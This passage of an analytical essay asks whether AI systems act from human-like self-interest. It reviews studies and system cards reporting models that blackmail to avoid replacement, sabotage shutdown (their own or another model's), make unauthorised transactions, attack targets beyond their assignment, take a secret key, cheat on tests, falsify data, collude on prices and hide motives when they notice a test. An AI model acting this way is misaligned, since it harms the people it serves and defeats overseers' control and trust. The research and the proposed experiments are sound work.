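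The bad training might also have damaged the network's ability to keep characters apart, leaving the Assistant more confused than greedy. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by giving a model harmful training while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in each persona as it did before. If the Assistant still turned bad while the other characters stayed distinct, confusion would not be the explanation.

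Blocking the model's representation of other people during training would test whether it was the source of the new motive. Drake and Eberstadt tried this kind of test with insecure code in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They first used a training method that takes less compute than training the whole network. Removing a harmful persona from the network's activity throughout this training reduced broad misalignment from 4.75 per cent to 1.6 per cent, while removing a random pattern left it at 4.4 per cent. The model still learned to write the insecure code. But when they trained the whole network while pushing it away from the persona, misalignment rose from about 24 per cent to about 51 per cent, apparently because the training overcompensated. The envy experiment would therefore have to use more than one training method.

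It should also vary who gets the money. A model that had copied the traders' want would rob the client far more readily when the money went to its own account, whereas one that had merely turned malicious might do it for anyone's benefit.

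## Whether present AI systems act from human-like self-interest

An assistant that moves its owner's money into an account of its own may want to be rich. But it may also have misunderstood him, or be acting like a crook because the conversation reads like a crime story. Four questions help to separate a motive from a performance:

- Does the conduct continue when the instructions are clear? The owner could forbid any transfer that he hasn't approved and see whether the transfers stop.
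- Does it appear outside role-play? Nobody should have cast the assistant as a greedy banker, and it should have no reason to think that the situation is a test.
- Does the system keep it up at a cost? An assistant that wants money should be willing to give up something else for it, such as a better score on its task.
- Does it serve the system rather than the task? If the assistant hides money so that it can trade better for its owner, it isn't taking the money for itself.

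An assistant that stops when told may still have a self-interested motive, but a weak one, just as a guest who wants the last slice of cake will leave it if the host asks. An assistant that carries on after being told to stop may simply be overeager to do its work. Of the four questions, only the question of who gains bears directly on self-interest. The other three help show whether an apparent case is genuine.

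### Models that rank themselves above people

Some of the most striking evidence of selfishness comes from a questionnaire. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes to choose between, from a set of 500. The outcomes were short statements, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted each model's answers with a formula that gives every outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*²:

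P(the model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

The normal distribution function Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances sum to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better the formula fitted. Large models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would form such a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

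GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued its own well-being more than a middle-class American's, and other AIs' well-being more than some people's. Models in general moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, but most larger models strongly disliked gaining power by force. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Consistent answers are weak evidence for that, because a model that accurately predicted someone else's preferences would also answer consistently. In the same study, the researchers had a Llama model simulate the preferences of American politicians and worked out the politicians' utilities in the same way, which does not show that the Llama model wanted what each politician wants.

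It is also unclear who "you" refers to when a model chooses whether "you" receive a parrot. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, it discounted the future in the same uneven pattern as people do. GPT-4o has no living expenses, so it was probably answering as a person would. It may likewise be answering as a self-interested person when it ranks its own well-being above an American's.

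The method can also turn a weak preference into a large exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of *N* units of something as *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. As a hypothetical example, suppose that *a* is 0.2 for both countries, that the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, and that *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68 per cent of the time. Yet it would take ten American lives to match one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln(10) is about 0.46. The comparison between GPT-4o and the American uses the same kind of curve.

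Such answers can also shift with wording. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders to remove any bias towards "A", but this makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between the options. The models were also not given the option of answering that two lives are worth the same, and the researchers note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright. The blogger thezvi warns in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that what models say about their own welfare depends heavily on the circumstances of the conversation.

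The evidence shows only that GPT-4o put itself first in stated choices, none of which required it to give anything up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives some reason to doubt that it would give something up for its own advantage. Mazeika and colleagues themselves say that their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

### Generosity and gambling

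In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play classic economic games about trust, fairness and cooperation, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than fifty countries. Where the chatbots differed from the average person, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. They acted roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's winnings.

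In a trust game, a player might start with 10 and pass any part of it to a partner, who receives three times as much and may return some. The two players average 5 if the first keeps everything and 15 if it passes everything, regardless of how much the partner returns. A selfish player would pass all 10 only if it expected more than 10 back.

But the money was imaginary, so even a greedy chatbot would have gained nothing by keeping it. The chatbots also behaved differently when the researchers changed how they described the same game. Post-training that rewards a pleasant manner would explain this generosity as well as concern for the partner would.

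It would be odd for an AI system that wanted money to gamble. Suppose a slot machine pays three times the stake on 30 per cent of spins. A stake of 10 returns 9 on average, and a player who bets everything each time has a 2.7 per cent chance of having any money after three spins. A sensible selfish agent would not play, but a good imitator of gamblers might double its stake after a loss and say that its luck was about to turn.

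*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports a search through the layers of two openly available models, Gemma and LLaMA, for activity linked to gambling behaviour. Such activity would help explain how a model gambles, but it wouldn't show that the model wants to win. The cost test can also mislead here, because a model that keeps betting does pay to continue, but with money that a selfish model would try to keep.

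*Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation, that training can favour immediate rewards over long-term accuracy. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, so training will teach it to guess rather than admit uncertainty. The paper reports that training based on findings about gamblers, including their aversion to losses, reduced such risk-taking.

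### Making money for somebody else

A model running a business has more chance to be greedy. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. It was designed to test whether models could stay coherent over a long period, and their performance often deteriorated. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several successors. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own machine. Other tests from 2026 put models in charge of online shops or a supermarket.

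*Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short outside summary, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 in Vending-Bench 2, 46 per cent more than the previous record of $5,478. The summary also lists price collusion, deception and false claims, and attributes them to an increased motivation to win at any cost.

An agent would have good reason to collude if only profit counted. Suppose two neighbouring machines each earn 50 a week when both charge a low price, and 75 when both charge a high one. If only one charges the low price, it takes all the customers and earns 100. If both agents keep to an agreement to charge the high price, each earns its owner 50% more than if both charged the low one. A greedy shopkeeper would make the same agreement, but the agent has been instructed to make money. It is serving a want, rather ruthlessly, and nothing suggests that it wants the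 profit for itself.

Most of these tests judge an agent mainly by the money it has accumulated. *AutoVend* points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. It reveals even less about what the agent would do with money the owner could never find.

Dishonesty can also outlast a clear instruction without being self-interested. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media:

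| What the model competed for | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

These are relative increases, so they don't show how common the bad behaviour was. If one post in fifty had contained disinformation before, about three in fifty would have contained it afterwards.

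The models did this even when El and Zou told them to stay truthful. But the sales go to the seller and the votes to the candidate, not to the model. Training favored text that won over the audience, and some of that text was false. A model trained this way can pick up the habit of exaggerating without caring who wins.

### Staying switched on

Survival is a better test of self-interest, since a system can at least benefit from staying on. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when a fictional company planned to replace them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the emotion experiments. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't end it.

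The scenario comes close to role-play, however. An AI that learns it will be replaced, and also learns a secret it could use for blackmail, is in a familiar kind of story. Anthropic had already reported similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4. In the description quoted in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, it refers to "extreme circumstances" and prompts that encouraged the behaviour. Many of the scenarios also gave the model a goal that its replacement would abandon, so avoiding replacement could have been a means to that goal. The blackmail might come from a fear of death copied from people, but the assigned goal and the dramatic scenario would explain most of it.

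*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in one such test. They concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

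That result doesn't settle the matter for every model. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes tests in which stricter wording usually reduced resistance without ending it, and slightly increased it in one model. The Gemini result can also be read another way. A reader commenting under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that a model may treat staying on as useful, but not useful enough to override an explicit order. If so, the clearer instruction outweighed an instrumental goal rather than clearing up a misunderstanding.

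On both readings, the model resists shutdown in order to complete its task. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would also resist after finishing the task, which a tester can check by letting it finish first. However, another reader, commenting on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, suspects that resisting shutdown to complete one task is a short-sighted form of general self-preservation, and expects a gradual transition from one to the other.

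Some models also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of working well together. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Dawn Song, who led the new work, told Fortune that her team's prompts had contained no such emphasis.

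So an overemphasised task doesn't explain the rescues. But saving a colleague isn't self-interest unless the model expects something in return. The friendly history may have mattered because it led the model to act like a loyal friend, a role common in human writing. That would be human-like behaviour, though almost the opposite of the envy that worries Zhao.

### What the 2026 system cards measured

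Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, includes a direct test of self-favouring. *Section 4b*, an outside summary, describes how testers ask a Claude model to rate transcripts and check whether it gives higher ratings when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

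This test is well designed because only the supposed author changes. A bias of 0.2 points would seldom change the result unless the contest was close. Even a large bias would look more like group loyalty than self-interest, because the judge gives up nothing when it marks and favours a whole family of models rather than itself.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports its best results so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was much less likely than other recent models to overstep its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Neither statement is specifically about selfishness, since a model that exceeds its limits for a user's benefit also does badly on the audit. The evaluation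 organisation METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release too, but it examined how far the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

Anthropic rated the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, as "very low". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that this rating was more reassuring than the evidence justified. It questions whether the behavioural measures capture what they are meant to, and points out that models can notice when they are being tested and that the AI judges were very similar to one another. The small bias in the marking test somewhat reduces the concern about Claude models judging each other, but a judge that doesn't favour models from its own family can still share their blind spots.

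OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail on what happens when instructions become clear. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy specifying when to ask for the user's approval. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often it attacked targets outside its assignment.

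| Conduct | Without the clearer instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sol makes unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Astra makes unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Astra attacks targets outside its assignment | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Most of Sol's unauthorised spending stopped once it knew when to ask, which suggests that this spending didn't come from a determination to steal. The remaining cases need another explanation. OpenAI attributes similar lapses in coding work mostly to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not expressly forbidden as allowed, which is a plausible explanation here too.

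To estimate how often such lapses would occur in practice, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, and found no case that was part of a broader misaligned plan. In one example, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read messages. In all four examples OpenAI describes, Astra overstepped while doing what the user had asked.

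Cheating on tests is different because a model gets the score without doing the work. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and placed copies of the answers in nearby systems that the models had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4 per cent of attempts and Astra in none. METR and Redwood Research found that agents joined the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

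A reward-seeking system pursues a score as an end in itself. The score is in a sense the system's own, so reward-seeking is closer to self-interest than overeager coding is. But it is hardly human-like, because students want good marks for what the marks will get them, and most would lose interest in an examiner's marking scheme after leaving school.

The finding that comes closest to showing Astra favouring itself is also the hardest to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which Apollo explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare.

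Perhaps Astra had skewed the data to help AI models and stopped when it learned that this would hurt them. Or perhaps it had cut corners on a dull job and took more care once it knew that accuracy mattered. Apollo could distinguish these explanations by repeating the task with data about hospital patients. If Astra falsified labels just as often, and stopped just as completely when it learned that this would harm patients, sympathy for AIs would not explain its behavior.

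Good behaviour in these tests is also hard to interpret. In 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Astra also controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol did, which makes a hidden motive harder to catch by reading that reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* treats some of the model's apparently better behaviour as a warning sign. That may be too suspicious, but a self-interested model would have good reason to behave well in a test it recognised.

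### Telling the explanations apart

Sorted by the explanation that fits best, the findings leave the place for copied human wants almost empty.

| Best explanation | Findings | Easily confused with | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or role | Collusion by vending agents; generosity in games; GPT-4o's high ranking of itself; most of the blackmail; rescuing a fellow model | A copied want | Give the model a different character, or give the profit to somebody else |
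| Reward-seeking, or a habit that rewards produced | Cheating on very hard tests; bluffing; lying to win customers | An instrumental goal | Tell the model that nobody will score this run |
| Instrumental goal | Resisting shutdown to finish a task | A wish to survive | Let the model finish, then switch it off |
| Copied human want | No clear case | Good imitation | Make the model pay for its own advantage |

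Several of these cases could be classified differently. The blackmail might belong under instrumental goals, since a model playing an ambitious executive and one protecting its assignment may write the same threatening email. Sol's attacks on the planted answers might show that it wanted the score, or that it thought its job was to get the answer.

One experiment on a vending agent could test most of these explanations together. Suppose the owner wants a profit of 5,000 by the end of the year and plainly tells the agent to take nothing for itself. Any profit beyond that doesn't affect the agent's score. Once the agent has reached the target, a supplier offers it a choice between a discount that saves the owner 100 and a payment of 60 into an account that only the agent can use. The agent can't spend that money on the business.

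An agent that follows its instructions takes the discount. One that seeks only a high score has no reason to prefer either offer, and one that wants money only to run the business has no use for the account. An agent with a copied want for money takes the 60.

The tester can then raise the discount until the agent gives up the payment. If the agent keeps choosing the payment until the discount reaches 180, it values its own money about three times as highly as its owner's. This would be an exchange rate like the ones in *Utility Engineering*, but based on what the agent gave up instead of its answers.

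As in the envy experiment, the money should go to somebody else in some runs, such as a charity or another AI. In others, the tester should describe the agent as a shopkeeper famous for honesty. If the agent refused the money in that role, and took it only when the prompt described an unscrupulous trader, the want would belong to the assigned role.

The agent must not suspect a trap, which is difficult to ensure with a model that so often recognises tests. It may help to slip the supplier's offer into replayed work of the kind OpenAI has used. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real run from a pair, Sol chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, not far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the offers should be far larger than 60, because an agent that refuses a small bribe may be waiting for one that is worth the risk.
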